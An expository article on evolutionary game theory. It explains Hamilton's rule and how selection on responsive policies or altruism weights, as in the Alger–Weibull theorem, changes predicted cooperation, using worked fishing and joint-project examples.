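# Cooperation when selection acts on whole policies rather than single actions

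## Hamilton's rule and the difference between an action and a policy

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when individuals that earn more leave more copies of themselves, either as offspring or as imitators. Helping others is an old puzzle in the field, since an individual that gives something up for another should leave fewer copies than one that keeps everything. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed an answer, now called Hamilton's rule. As Allen (2025) states it in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, selection favours a cooperative behaviour if br > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the actor and r is the relatedness between them.

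Biologists usually apply Hamilton's rule to the helpful act itself, as if individuals inherited a fixed amount of help. But many agents, such as people and trained computer programs, have a policy for deciding what to do, and the decision often depends on what the partner does. In *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, the economists Alger and Weibull (2012) showed that selection on policies can lead to a different amount of cooperation than selection on actions. The reason lies in what Hamilton's rule assumes, which a small game can illustrate.

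### The donation game

Two agents meet, and each of them either cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent earns the following:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Agent defects | b = 3 | 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does, but two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

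If a large population plays this game in random pairs, everyone has the same chance x of meeting a cooperator, where x is the share of cooperators. A cooperator therefore earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. Even when nine in ten agents cooperate, cooperators get 1.7 and defectors get 2.7. Defectors multiply faster at every value of x, and the population's average payoff, 2x, falls towards zero as their share grows.

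Bergstrom proves a version of this for groups of any size in *Evolution of Social Behavior* (2002). Suppose that cooperators and defectors are equally likely to be grouped with cooperators, and that a prisoner's dilemma among the founders of each group determines how many descendants each founder leaves. Then the only stable outcome is a population of defectors. So cooperation can last only if the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, or if cooperators are more likely than defectors to be grouped with other cooperators.

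### Relatedness as assortment

Hamilton had relatives in mind, but his rule also applies to unrelated agents, provided cooperators and defectors differ in how often they meet cooperators. Bergstrom defines an index of assortativity as the probability that a cooperator meets another cooperator minus the probability that a defector meets one. Equivalently, suppose a fraction r of agents always get a partner of their own type and everyone else draws a partner at random. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x, and the difference is r. This index also equals the covariance between partners' types divided by the variance of types, a ratio that *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes as a widely used measure of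 relatedness.

When a variant is rare, ordinary members of the population almost never meet it, so r simplifies to the chance that a carrier's partner is also a carrier.

Suppose each child copies the behaviour of one of its two parents at random, and the parents did not choose each other for their behaviour. Two full siblings copy the same parent half the time, and so behave the same way. When they copy different parents, they match only by chance, so r = 1/2. For half siblings r is 1/4, and for first cousins it is 1/8.

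Assortment can also arise without kinship, when neighbours imitate each other or agents choose their partners. In these cases r need not be constant. Bergstrom describes a population in which each agent is labelled "cooperator" or "defector", sometimes wrongly. Everyone prefers a partner labelled "cooperator", so agents with the same label end up together. When true cooperators are very rare, most agents labelled "cooperator" are actually defectors, and the label helps nobody. When nearly everyone cooperates, even the agents labelled "defector" are mostly cooperators. Assortment is therefore zero at both extremes and positive in between, and in a game with additive payoffs the population settles at a mixture of the two types.

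### Deriving the rule

Take a population of defectors and introduce a rare cooperator. With probability r its partner is another cooperator, and it earns b − c. Otherwise its partner defects, and it earns −c. Its expected payoff is

r(b − c) + (1 − r)(−c) = rb − c.

When cooperators are rare, defectors almost never meet one, so they earn 0. A cooperator does better than they do if rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule.

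With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation needs r above 1/3. Full siblings meet this condition, and a rare cooperator among them earns 0.5. A rare cooperator earns −0.25 among half siblings and −0.625 among cousins, so defection wins in both cases. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* states that the classical rule predicts cooperation between full siblings when b > 2c.

As long as r is constant, this result holds for any share x of cooperators in the population, including when they are common. A cooperator's probability of receiving b is higher than a defector's by r, and the cooperator loses c, so its payoff minus the defector's is rb − c at every x. If cooperators can invade the population, they therefore go on to take it over.

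### Evolutionary stability

Theorists usually ask a slightly different question, which is whether a trait can hold its position once it is common. A trait is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone has it, it earns more than any rare variant. Write w(x, y) for the payoff of an agent with trait x whose partner has trait y. In a population of x, nearly every x meets another x and earns w(x, x). A rare y meets another y with probability r and an x otherwise. Trait x is therefore stable against y if

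w(x, x) > (1 − r)·w(y, x) + r·w(y, y).

Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives this test with a tie-breaker, which applies when the two sides are equal and requires x to start doing better than y as y becomes slightly more common.

In the donation game, defection passes the test when 0 > 3r − 1, or r < 1/3, and cooperation passes it when 2 > 3(1 − r), or r > 1/3. Exactly one of the two behaviours is therefore stable, except when r = 1/3. This is a special feature of games in which costs and benefits are additive.

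In a stag hunt with payoffs that Bergstrom uses, two cooperators earn 4 each, a defector earns 3 whatever its partner does, and a cooperator with a defecting partner earns 0. Both behaviours are stable under random matching, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 3 while the others earn 4, and a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while the others earn 3. Rare cooperators can spread among defectors only if 4r > 3, but once they are common they need no assortment to persist. Switching to cooperation gains 1 with a cooperating partner and loses 3 with a defecting one, so no single b and c can describe this game.

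Cases like this are one reason biologists still argue about how general Hamilton's rule is. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes to settle the argument with a family of nested rules, which differ in how an individual's fitness depends on its own behaviour and that of others. The plain rule works for the donation game, but applying it to other games takes more care, even before policies are considered.

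### Actions that come in degrees

Many actions vary in degree. A version of Hamilton's rule covers these actions in terms of small changes, and comparisons with policy-level selection rely on this version.

Suppose everyone takes action x, and a rare variant takes a slightly different action y. The variant's expected payoff is the right-hand side of the stability test, (1 − r)·w(y, x) + r·w(y, y). If x is stable, this expression has to peak at y = x, so its slope there must be zero. A small change in y affects the variant's payoff through its own action for certain. It also affects it through the partner's action, but only in the fraction r of meetings in which the partner carries the same variant. So the condition is

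(marginal effect of own action on oneself) + r × (marginal effect of the partner's action on oneself) = 0.

Alger and Weibull, in *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule*, call this the no-drift condition. It is necessary for stability but not sufficient, since the slope can also be zero at a low point. They also point out that the same equation would hold if each agent chose its action deliberately and gave its partner's payoff r times the weight of its own. Action-level selection thus produces agents that behave as if their altruism weight (α) were r.

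A fishing example from Alger puts numbers on this. Two agents fish in one lake. An agent that puts in effort x while its partner puts in effort y earns (10 − y/2)x − x², so each agent's fishing makes the other's less productive. The marginal effect of one's own effort is 10 − y/2 − 2x, and the marginal effect of the partner's effort is −x/2. Setting y = x and solving the condition gives

x = 10 / (2.5 + 0.5r).

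Cooperation in this game means fishing less. Unrelated agents (r = 0) fish with effort 4 and earn 16 each. With r = 1/2, effort drops to about 3.64 and earnings rise to about 16.5. The best common effort is 3.33, which earns each agent 16.7, but selection would reach it only at r = 1.

The donation game fits the same condition if agents can give any amount of help up to some limit. The marginal effect of one's own help is −1 and that of the partner's help is 3, so the sum, with the partner's effect weighted by relatedness r, is 3r − 1 at every level of help. This is zero only when r = 1/3. Help therefore rises to its limit if r is above 1/3 and falls to nothing if r is below it.

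### What selection can act on

So far the inherited trait has been an action. In the lake example, an agent would be born to fish with effort 4, no matter who else is there. Much of the classic theory also treats the trait as an action. In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, for instance, individuals are hardwired to cooperate or defect.

An agent might instead inherit a policy, a rule that specifies what it does in each situation, including how it responds to its partner. One such policy in the lake is "fish with effort 5, minus a quarter of my partner's effort". The slope of this rule, −1/4, is its responsiveness (ρ), the change in the agent's effort when its partner's effort rises by one unit. Alger reviews biological models with such rules, in which two animals adjust to each other over repeated rounds until their efforts settle. Reciprocal strategies,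 such as copying a partner's last move in a repeated donation game, are policies too.

An agent might instead inherit a preference and work out what to do from it. Suppose it cares about its own earnings plus α times its partner's. In the lake example, its best effort is then 5 − (1 + α)y/4. An agent with α = 0 cares only about itself and follows the policy just described, 5 − y/4. An agent with α = 1/2 follows a steeper policy, 5 − 3y/8, so it reduces its effort more when its partner fishes hard. In this sense, a preference is a compact way to encode a policy, and it also applies to games the agent has never played.

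If one lake holds agents with the fixed effort 4, another holds agents that follow the rule 5 − y/4, and a third holds agents with α = 0, everyone in all three lakes fishes with effort 4. An observer could not tell the lakes apart until someone fished with a different effort. If a newcomer fishes with effort 6, a partner with a fixed action stays at 4, while a partner with the policy or the preference cuts back to 3.5 once it can see or predict the newcomer's effort. The newcomer has then changed its partner's behaviour without sharing any trait with it. The action-level condition omits this effect because it lets a variant affect the partner's action only through r, the chance that the partner also carries the variant. Alger and Weibull explicitly describe the standard approach as assuming, in effect, that individuals know nothing about their partners' inclinations or fail to use what they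 know.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the terms of game theory with those of reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards. A deterministic policy in reinforcement learning is a pure strategy in game theory, and both are complete plans for every contingency. A fixed action is then a policy that ignores the partner. The difference between action-level and policy-level selection is that only constant policies can arise in the first, while responsive ones can also arise in the second.

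Hamilton's logic still holds when policies evolve, because the derivation of the no-drift condition does not assume that the trait is an action. The derivation also applies to slopes or altruism weights, provided that one calculates the payoffs after the partners have responded to each other. Alger and Weibull accept that the rule holds in this abstract sense. Whether the rule, applied to actions, still predicts the actions that agents end up taking is an open question.

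### Selection and training by gradient

Policies can also come from training. The policy gradient is the direction of change in a policy's parameters (its adjustable numbers) that raises expected reward fastest. A learning program estimates this direction from experience, takes a small step along it and repeats, so actions that earn more than the policy's current average tend to become more likely. This is close to the replicator equation, the standard description of selection, in which the share of each variant grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Garrido-Merchán recounts a 1997 proof by the economists Börgers and Sarin that one simple learning rule follows the replicator equation when its steps become very small. The policy gradients in common use differ from it slightly. Most programs keep a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with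 a function called the softmax. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) showed that each score then changes in proportion to the action's advantage multiplied by its probability, so a good action that the policy rarely tries becomes more likely only slowly. With two actions and a fixed difference in reward, the log-odds of the better one grow about 25 times more slowly when the policy chooses it 1% of the time than when it chooses it half the time, whereas under the replicator equation they grow equally fast in both cases. A modified method, the natural gradient, gives the replicator equation exactly, according to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites a proof that evolutionarily stable strategies in symmetric two-player games are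 also stable under the ordinary softmax version. But *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) shows that in a population of learners the "fitness" of a policy can depend on how the agents learn, while the standard replicator equation takes fitness as given.

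## How selecting responses changes the amount of cooperation

Hamilton's rule can hold for policies but wrongly predict the actions those policies lead to. Alger and Weibull proved this in 2012 for agents that inherit an altruism weight (α) and choose their actions to suit it. In social dilemmas, such agents cooperate less than the action-level rule predicts if their actions are strategic substitutes, meaning that each agent gains less from doing more when the other does more. They cooperate more than the rule predicts if their actions are strategic complements, meaning that this gain grows instead. The fishing lake is an example of substitutes, and hauling a heavy boat up a beach is an example of complements, since one person pulling alone hardly moves it.

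### Agents that know each other's weights

In the model, agents from a large population meet in pairs and play a game. Each agent inherits a weight α between −1 and 1 that it places on its partner's payoff, where a negative weight means spite. Both agents know both weights, and they play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither agent wants to change its own action if the other's stays the same. Selection then depends only on material payoffs, so the number of copies an altruist leaves depends on what it earns itself, even though it also values its partner's payoff.

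The fishing lake shows how this knowledge can let spite spread. Two selfish agents there settle on effort 4 and earn 16 each. Alger puts a rare agent with α = −1/2 among selfish ones. This agent dislikes its partner's catch, so it fishes harder, and the selfish partner cuts back because there is less to catch. The spiteful agent settles on effort 4.52 and the selfish one on 3.87, and the spiteful agent earns about 16.02. This small advantage is enough for spite to spread while it is rare, even among agents that meet at random.

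The spiteful agent gains only because its partner reacts. With the partner at 3.87, it could earn 16.26 by reducing its effort to 4.03, as a selfish agent would. But a partner that knew it was facing a selfish agent would have stayed at 4. A spiteful preference commits the agent to overfishing, and the agent gains more from its partner's reaction than it loses by overfishing. If agents could not see each other's weights, the partner would have nothing to react to and this advantage would disappear.

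When agents in this lake meet at random, selection on weights settles at α = −0.2. Everyone then fishes with effort 4.17 and earns about 15.6, less than a population of selfish agents earns. So the ability to respond to a partner can make the whole population poorer.

The economists Bester and Güth, who began this line of work, allowed only weights from 0 to 1, so they would have missed this result. Others later allowed negative weights. Alger reports that Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel then extended the result beyond the lake example, showing that in a broad class of smooth games, a population of selfish agents cannot keep out every other preference when agents can see what their partners want.

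### The theorem

Alger and Weibull brought relatedness (r) into this model. Suppose that a weight α is locally stable, meaning evolutionarily stable against slightly different weights. As Alger and Weibull state it, the theorem is that

- α is below r if the actions are strategic substitutes,
- α is above r if they are strategic complements,
- α equals r if they are independent, meaning that one agent's action has no effect on what the other gains from doing more.

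The donation game with adjustable amounts of help is an example of the last case. A gift reduces its giver's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner gives, so altruists do not adjust their giving to one another, and Hamilton's rule predicts the stable weight correctly.

The theorem requires that each pair of weights lead to exactly one equilibrium, and that this equilibrium not be at the edge of the range of possible actions. It shows where a stable weight must lie if there is one, but does not prove that one exists.

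### Deriving the stable weight

The theorem follows from a formula for α, which takes only a few steps to derive. In a population where everyone has weight α and takes the same action, let s be the marginal effect of an agent's action on its own payoff, and let p be the marginal effect of its partner's action on that payoff. Since the two agents are in the same position, p is also the marginal effect of an agent's action on its partner's payoff.

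Each agent has chosen the action it likes best, so a small change in that action brings it no gain by its own standard. This gives s + αp = 0, or s = −αp.

When a rare mutant with a slightly different weight meets an ordinary member of the population, the new weight shifts the mutant's action by a small amount, which we can take as one unit. The partner responds by shifting its own action by ρ units, where ρ is its responsiveness, so the mutant's payoff changes by s + ρp.

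When two mutants meet, both weights have changed. Each agent's action shifts by 1 because of its own new weight and by ρ because of its partner's, for a total of 1 + ρ. The payoff therefore changes by (1 + ρ)(s + p).

A mutant meets another mutant with probability r. Its average change in payoff is

(1 − r)(s + ρp) + r(1 + ρ)(s + p) = (1 + rρ)s + (r + ρ)p.

If α is stable, this must be zero, which is the no-drift condition again. Replacing s with −αp gives α(1 + rρ) = r + ρ, or

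α = (r + ρ) / (1 + rρ).

Without responses (ρ = 0), the stable weight is r, as in Hamilton's rule. Without relatedness (r = 0), it is ρ, so agents value their partners exactly as much as their partners respond to them. This explains the spite in the lake, where ρ is negative because partners fish less when an agent fishes more.

Subtracting r from both sides shows how far the stable weight departs from Hamilton's prediction:

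α − r = ρ(1 − r²) / (1 + rρ).

The departure has the same sign as ρ. Agents with altruism weights do less when their partner does more if actions are substitutes, and do more if actions are complements. So ρ is negative in the first case and positive in the second, which proves the theorem. The departure also shrinks to zero as r approaches 1, because agents that always meet copies of themselves have no strangers to influence.

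Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, reached the same equation from a more detailed model, in which pairs live in separate groups and some of their offspring migrate. They also gave their agents a different preference, in which each agent places some weight (κ, the Kantian weight) on what it would earn if its partner acted as it does. In their numerical example, the stable weight stays close to 0.98 when relatedness is 0.98, however strongly the two actions interact. When relatedness is 0.25, it varies from 0 to about 0.6 as the actions change from substitutes to complements. Responses therefore matter most among distant relatives and strangers.

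### Why relatedness and responsiveness do not simply add up

The same formula turns up in a model that has no altruism weights at all. In Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, two agents play the donation game over and over. Each has an inborn preference for cooperating or defecting. In every round it overrides this preference with probability ρ and copies what its partner did in the round before. When both types copy equally often and both are equally likely to meet their own kind, cooperators increase if

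b/c > (1 + rρ) / (r + ρ).

This is Hamilton's rule with (r + ρ)/(1 + rρ) in place of r. With b = 3 and c = 1, the relatedness of half siblings (r = 1/4) is below the required c/b = 1/3, but cooperation spreads among them if they copy each other more than one time in eleven. Relatedness and responsiveness are interchangeable here because swapping r and ρ doesn't change the formula's result.

Both r and ρ make a helper more likely to receive help, and their combined effect on selection is (r + ρ) divided by (1 + rρ). This is how much the partner's action moves for each unit that one's own action moves. When a mutant's weight or inborn preference shifts its action by one unit, the partner does r + ρ more on average. The mutant's own action then moves further, because in the fraction r of meetings where the partner is a mutant too, the partner also does more, and the first mutant responds to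 that by ρ. Its own action therefore moves by 1 + rρ on average, and it bears the cost of the whole movement. Van Cleve and Akçay point out that an earlier attempt to unify the theory simply added r and ρ, which leaves out this extra movement.

The correction is small when both numbers are small. With r and ρ both at 0.1, the sum is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.198. With both at 0.6, the sum is 1.2, which would have agents care more about their partners than about themselves, while the formula gives 0.88. It never exceeds 1 as long as r and ρ are both below 1. (Physicists use the same formula to add velocities in special relativity, where nothing may exceed the speed of light.)

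The repeated game also shows that the link between complements and positive responses comes from altruism weights. In a donation game the actions are independent, so agents with altruism weights have ρ = 0, while agents that copy their partners have a positive ρ. How much agents respond therefore depends on the kind of policy they can inherit as well as on the game, and selection can act on the responsiveness itself.

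### A worked example

Two agents contribute to a joint project. An agent that contributes x while its partner contributes y earns

x + y + kxy − x².

Each contribution benefits both agents, but contributing x lowers the contributor's own payoff by x². The number k measures how the contributions interact. They are substitutes if k is negative, as when two people look for the same lost key, and complements if k is positive.

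An agent with weight α does best by contributing (1 + α)(1 + ky)/2. The slope of this policy is its responsiveness, ρ = k(1 + α)/2. Note that ρ depends on α: the more an agent cares about its partner, the more strongly it reacts to what its partner does. When both agents have the same weight, each of them contributes

x = (1 + α) / (2 − k(1 + α)).

Selection on actions produces the contribution this expression gives for α = r. Two agents maximizing their joint payoff would contribute the amount it gives for α = 1. To find the result of selection on weights, we substitute ρ = k(1 + α)/2 into the formula for the stable weight and solve for α. For full siblings and k = −0.5, this gives α² − 9α + 2 = 0, whose only solution between −1 and 1 is 0.228.

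| k | r | Contribution under selection on actions | Stable α | Contribution under selection on weights | Best joint contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.400 | −0.200 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.228 | 0.470 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.200 | 0.772 | 1.591 | 2.000 |

Siblings whose contributions are substitutes give 14% less than the action-level rule predicts, and each earns 0.609 instead of 0.645. Siblings whose contributions are complements give a third more than the rule predicts, and each earns 1.92 instead of 1.68, out of a possible 2. With complements, even strangers contribute 50% more than the rule predicts, because each gains from being known to contribute a lot.

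An example with k = −0.5 shows how selection undoes Hamilton's prediction. Siblings in the starting population have α = 1/2 and contribute 0.545 each. A rare mutant with α = 0.228 contributes only 0.434 when its sibling has α = 1/2, and the sibling partly compensates by raising its own contribution to 0.587. The mutant earns 0.706 in these pairs, which make up half of its meetings. In the other half, its sibling is also a mutant, and each earns 0.609. The mutant therefore averages 0.657, more than the 0.645 that everyone else earns. If it had inherited a fixed contribution of 0.434 and ordinary siblings had stayed at 0.545, it would have averaged 0.629 and died out.

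The formula gives the weights at which a small change makes no difference to a mutant's payoff, but such a weight could be a minimum rather than a maximum. Alger and Lehmann looked for general conditions that would rule this out but found no simple ones, so each game has to be checked separately. Here the second derivative of the mutant's payoff with respect to its weight is negative in both cases, about −0.33 for the siblings with k = −0.5 and about −2.1 for those with k = 0.5, so both weights are maxima. Larger changes also lower the mutant's payoff. Among siblings with α = 0.228, who earn 0.609, a selfish mutant earns 0.600 and one with a weight of 1/2 earns 0.597. Among siblings with α = 0.772, who earn 1.92, mutants with weights of 1/2 and 1 both earn about 1.85. A population that starts at another weight moves towards the stable one, since slightly higher weights do better below it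 and slightly lower weights do better above it.

The theorem gives a robust direction for the effect, but the size depends on which preferences are available, a psychological assumption that the theory does not supply. If the siblings have Kantian weights instead of altruism weights, the same formula gives κ = 0.4 for k = −0.5 and κ = 0.6 for k = 0.5, with contributions of 0.519 and 1.333. Both contributions lie on the same side of Hamilton's prediction as before, but much closer to it. A Kantian agent reasons partly about what would happen if both agents acted alike, and that part of its reasoning ignores what the partner actually does. It therefore responds less to the partner, with a ρ of −0.125 instead of −0.307 when contributions are substitutes.

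### Siblings who share risk

In *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution*, Alger and Weibull (2009) analyzed a more realistic case. Two siblings each choose how hard to work. Hard work makes a good harvest more likely but not certain. Once both have seen their harvests, either one may give part of its own to the other. Each sibling places the weight α on the other's welfare, and this is its only reason to give.

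Altruism affects effort in two ways. A sibling who expects help after a bad harvest has less reason to work, which Alger and Weibull call the free-rider effect. A sibling who wants to be able to help has more reason to work, which they call the empathy effect. If both siblings care only a little about each other, neither ever gives anything and both effects are absent. At intermediate levels of altruism the free-rider effect is stronger, so siblings work less than selfish ones would. At high levels the empathy effect is stronger. Alger and Weibull cite some evidence of both effects in real families. A study of Mali found that people who received money from relatives worked less. Census data from Slavonia in 1698 show that households with better-supplied relatives grew a wider range of crops, although the researchers had expected these households to take fewer precautions.

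The siblings would be best off with full altruism, α = 1. Hamilton's rule suggests α = 1/2, and Alger and Weibull confirm that selection would lead there if effort were fixed. When siblings choose their effort, the stable α is below 1/2. A mutant that cares slightly less about its sibling also works less, because being able to help matters less to it, and its more generous sibling bears part of the consequences. This gives the mutant an extra advantage that it would not have if effort were fixed and the siblings chose only how much to share.

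In their simulations, the stable weight is lower still in harsh environments, where harvests vary more or effort pays less, so hardship favours weaker family ties. People in these environments already work hard, so a selfish mutant saves more by slacking off. It also risks less, since its sibling is working hard too.

Alger suggests that family generosity might therefore differ between regions with different histories. Whale hunting in the Arctic rewarded teamwork and would have favoured weights above r, while in farm work people's efforts were arguably substitutes. This conjecture about the past can't be checked without first knowing which kind of game people mostly played.

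### Whether Hamilton's rule has failed

Hamilton's rule fails here as a rule about single acts. It predicts that full siblings will help whenever b > 2c. In the worked example with k = −0.5, however, they stop contributing when a little more help would still give the other sibling 4.4 times what it costs the helper. With k = 0.5, they keep contributing until the benefit is only 1.3 times the cost.

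Alger and Weibull add that Hamilton's rule still holds "in an abstract sense". One can imagine a larger game in which a strategy is a weight α, and the payoff is what an agent earns once the partners have settled on their actions. In that game, the cost and benefit of a slightly higher weight both include the effects of the partner's response. In the terms of the derivation, the cost is (α − ρ)p and the benefit is (1 − αρ)p. For the siblings with k = −0.5, these are 0.535p and 1.070p, and for those with k = 0.5 they are 0.329p and 0.658p. In both cases the benefit is exactly twice the cost, as Hamilton's rule requires for full siblings when selection no longer changes the weight.

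One could also keep the rule by leaving the costs and benefits of the act unchanged and redefining r as the degree to which partners' actions are associated, whatever the reason. In terms of the original relatedness r and responsiveness ρ, this is (r + ρ)/(1 + rρ), and the rule then gives the right action by construction. Van Cleve and Akçay argue against merging relatedness and responsiveness, since they are distinct causes that can change separately.

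Either repair makes the rule true, but field biologists still can't apply it as they would like, by measuring only an act's cost, its benefit and how closely the individuals are related. They also need to know how partners respond.

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, distinguish Hamilton's condition for a gene to spread from his idea that evolved organisms will behave as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, which is roughly their own reproductive success plus r times that of their relatives. They show that both hold in an ordinary donation game between agents with fixed behaviour. In Alger and Weibull's model, the condition for spreading still holds when applied to weights, but the agents act as if they valued their siblings at 0.228 or 0.772, rather than the 1/2 that maximising inclusive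 fitness would require.

### Costs and benefits by regression or by counterfactual

Biologists' older dispute over the generality of Hamilton's rule has little to do with responses. In 2010, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued that the rule almost never holds. Abbot and many co-signatories replied that the theory behind the rule is as general as the theory of natural selection. In *Inclusive Fitness* (2016), van Veelen, Allen and colleagues trace the disagreement to two ways of defining b and c, which give the same values in simple games but different values in others.

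The counterfactual method works by calculating what would happen if an individual behaved differently. Suppose that b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.4 in the donation game, but help is partly redundant, so two cooperators earn 1 each instead of 2. A defector with a defecting partner would lose 1 by switching to cooperation, and its partner would gain 3. Since 0.4 × 3 is more than 1, the rule predicts that cooperation will spread. But a rare cooperator meets another cooperator only 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 on average. Defectors earn 0, so cooperation does not spread.

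If one starts from the cooperators, however, the rule favours defection. A rare cooperator that switched to defection would gain 1.4 on average and its partner would lose 2.6, and 0.4 × 2.6 is less than 1.4. Van Veelen and colleagues found that the original version of the method, which Karlin and Matessi proposed in the 1980s, can favour each behaviour over the other at the same time. Their own version avoids this contradiction but can still get the direction of selection wrong.

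The regression method estimates b and c from the existing population by fitting a straight-line equation that predicts each individual's payoff from its own behaviour and its partner's. The coefficient on the partner's behaviour is b, and the coefficient on the individual's own behaviour, with the sign reversed, is c. When cooperators are very rare in the game with redundant help, this gives a benefit of 2.71 and a cost of 1.29. Because 0.4 × 2.71 is less than 1.29, the rule correctly predicts that cooperation will die out. With b and c defined this way, the rule always predicts the direction of change correctly. In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, van Veelen (2018) finds that the rule can be violated under the counterfactual method but not under the regression method.

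The regression figures, however, hold only for one population at one moment. If nearly everyone in the same game cooperates, the benefit falls to 2.29 and the cost rises to 1.71, although the payoffs are the same. *Hamilton's Rule in Non-Additive Games* (Tudge, Brede and colleagues, 2014) defends the rule but accepts a limitation of this kind. It shows how to rewrite any symmetric game as one with separate costs and benefits, if these can vary with the share of cooperators. It also shows that the rule stays useful even when no fixed b and c describe the game. In one of its examples, a snowdrift game (in which it pays to cooperate with a defector and to defect on a cooperator), cooperation still increases with relatedness. Cooperators make up half the population at r = 0, five sixths at r = 0.25 and all of it once r exceeds 1/3.

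Van Veelen and colleagues raise a more serious problem. The rule holds for any straight-line equation, whichever variables it includes, so someone has to decide which equation describes the population best. By any sensible standard, the best equation will sometimes have a curved term, and then the benefit is no longer a single number. Van Veelen made this point again in 2025. Those who claim the rule is fully general derive it from the Price equation, an accounting identity for evolutionary change, and he complains that they borrow regression coefficients from statistics without worrying, as statisticians do, about the choice of model.

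Van Veelen's remedy is a family of nested rules, which adds terms to the rule as the model becomes more complex. If help has a curved effect on reproductive success, Allen explains, the rule gains a second benefit term with its own measure of relatedness: b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ > c. The reviewers of van Veelen's paper agreed that there is no reason to insist on rb > c when one can add as many terms as the case needs. In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen describes the result as closing the debate and as a more powerful framework for future work. The result explains how both sides could be right by their own definitions, but it is less clear whether biologists will give up rb > c for a family of longer rules.

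If the regression side won, biologists would have a rule that no observation could contradict or support. It would still be useful for bookkeeping, because it sorts the causes of any change into effects on oneself and effects on others, but one must know the payoffs and who met whom before one can calculate b and c. If the counterfactual side won, the rule would make risky predictions but apply only to some games. In a game with two behaviours, it is reliable if switching lowers one's own payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does. For an action that varies by degrees, it is enough that payoffs are close to linear over small changes in a nearly uniform population. Even then, failures of the rule are hard to detect in nature. Van Veelen and colleagues note that one can measure a violation only where both behaviours persist side by side, since otherwise selection has already removed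 the one needed for comparison.

The contributions in the worked example would be the same whichever side won. The siblings make small adjustments in a smooth game, where the counterfactual method usually works well, but it gives the wrong answer if applied to the contribution alone. That calculation increases one sibling's contribution slightly and holds the other's fixed, when in fact the other sibling would respond. The correct calculation changes one sibling's weight and lets both siblings respond. Adding curved terms to the rule does not fix the error, because the rule would still lack ρ.

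## Which response rules selection favours

In the fishing lake and the joint project, agents inherited a weight on their partner's payoff, and their responsiveness (ρ) followed from that weight. But an agent could also inherit the response itself. A bird that works harder when its mate slackens may be following an inborn rule, and selection can then act on how strongly it reacts. Theorists have studied such rules in negotiations, where two partners keep adjusting to each other until their actions settle, and in repeated games, where they choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In both settings, some of these rules can sustain cooperation between strangers. But many rules do equally well, so we often can't predict from stability alone which will evolve.

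### Negotiating an amount of help

*Incorporating rules for responding into evolutionary games* (McNamara, Gasson and Houston, 1999) replaced the fixed actions of earlier models with rules for responding. The standard example is a pair of parents who each decide how much effort to put into feeding their young.

The simplest rule is a straight line with slope ρ, like the rule 5 − y/4 in the fishing lake example. Suppose one agent's rule is 0.4 − 2y/3, where y is the partner's latest offer, and the other's is 0.3 − y/2. If the first agent opens with 0.4, the second answers with 0.1. The first then offers 0.33, the second 0.13, and the offers approach 0.3 and 0.15. Only these final amounts count towards the payoffs. Offers always settle if both slopes lie between −1 and 1.

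In a donation game where receiving y adds 2y to a player's payoff and giving x subtracts x², two partners do best if each gives 1, for a payoff of 1 each. Suppose that everyone's rule has slope ρ and that every pair settles on a gift of u. A mutant whose rule leads it to give slightly more loses 2u for each extra unit, but its partner responds with ρ extra units, which add 2ρ to the mutant's payoff. The rule can be stable only if this gain equals the loss, so that u = ρ, because otherwise a mutant would benefit from giving slightly more or slightly less.

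In *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, André and Day (2007) write the general condition as ρb = c, where ρ is responsiveness and b and c are the benefit and cost of a little more help. This is Hamilton's rule with equality, and with responsiveness in place of relatedness. Unlike relatedness, which is set externally by who meets whom, responsiveness is part of the evolving rule. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, the slope and the gift, so the solutions form a curve. In the example, agents with a slope of 0.2 can settle on gifts of 0.2 and earn 0.36 each, and agents with a slope of 0.5 can settle on gifts of 0.5 and earn 0.75 each. Agents that ignore each other give nothing, and they also satisfy the condition.

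Taylor and Day (2003) discovered this curve in *Stability in negotiation games and the emergence of cooperation* and used it to correct McNamara, Gasson and Houston, who had found a single stable rule, under which parents provide less care than they would without negotiating. A linear rule has a slope and an intercept, and each gives a condition for stability. Taylor and Day found that the two conditions are the same equation, so they do not pick out a single rule. They coincide because changing a mutant's slope or intercept only moves the point on the resident's line where the negotiation settles.

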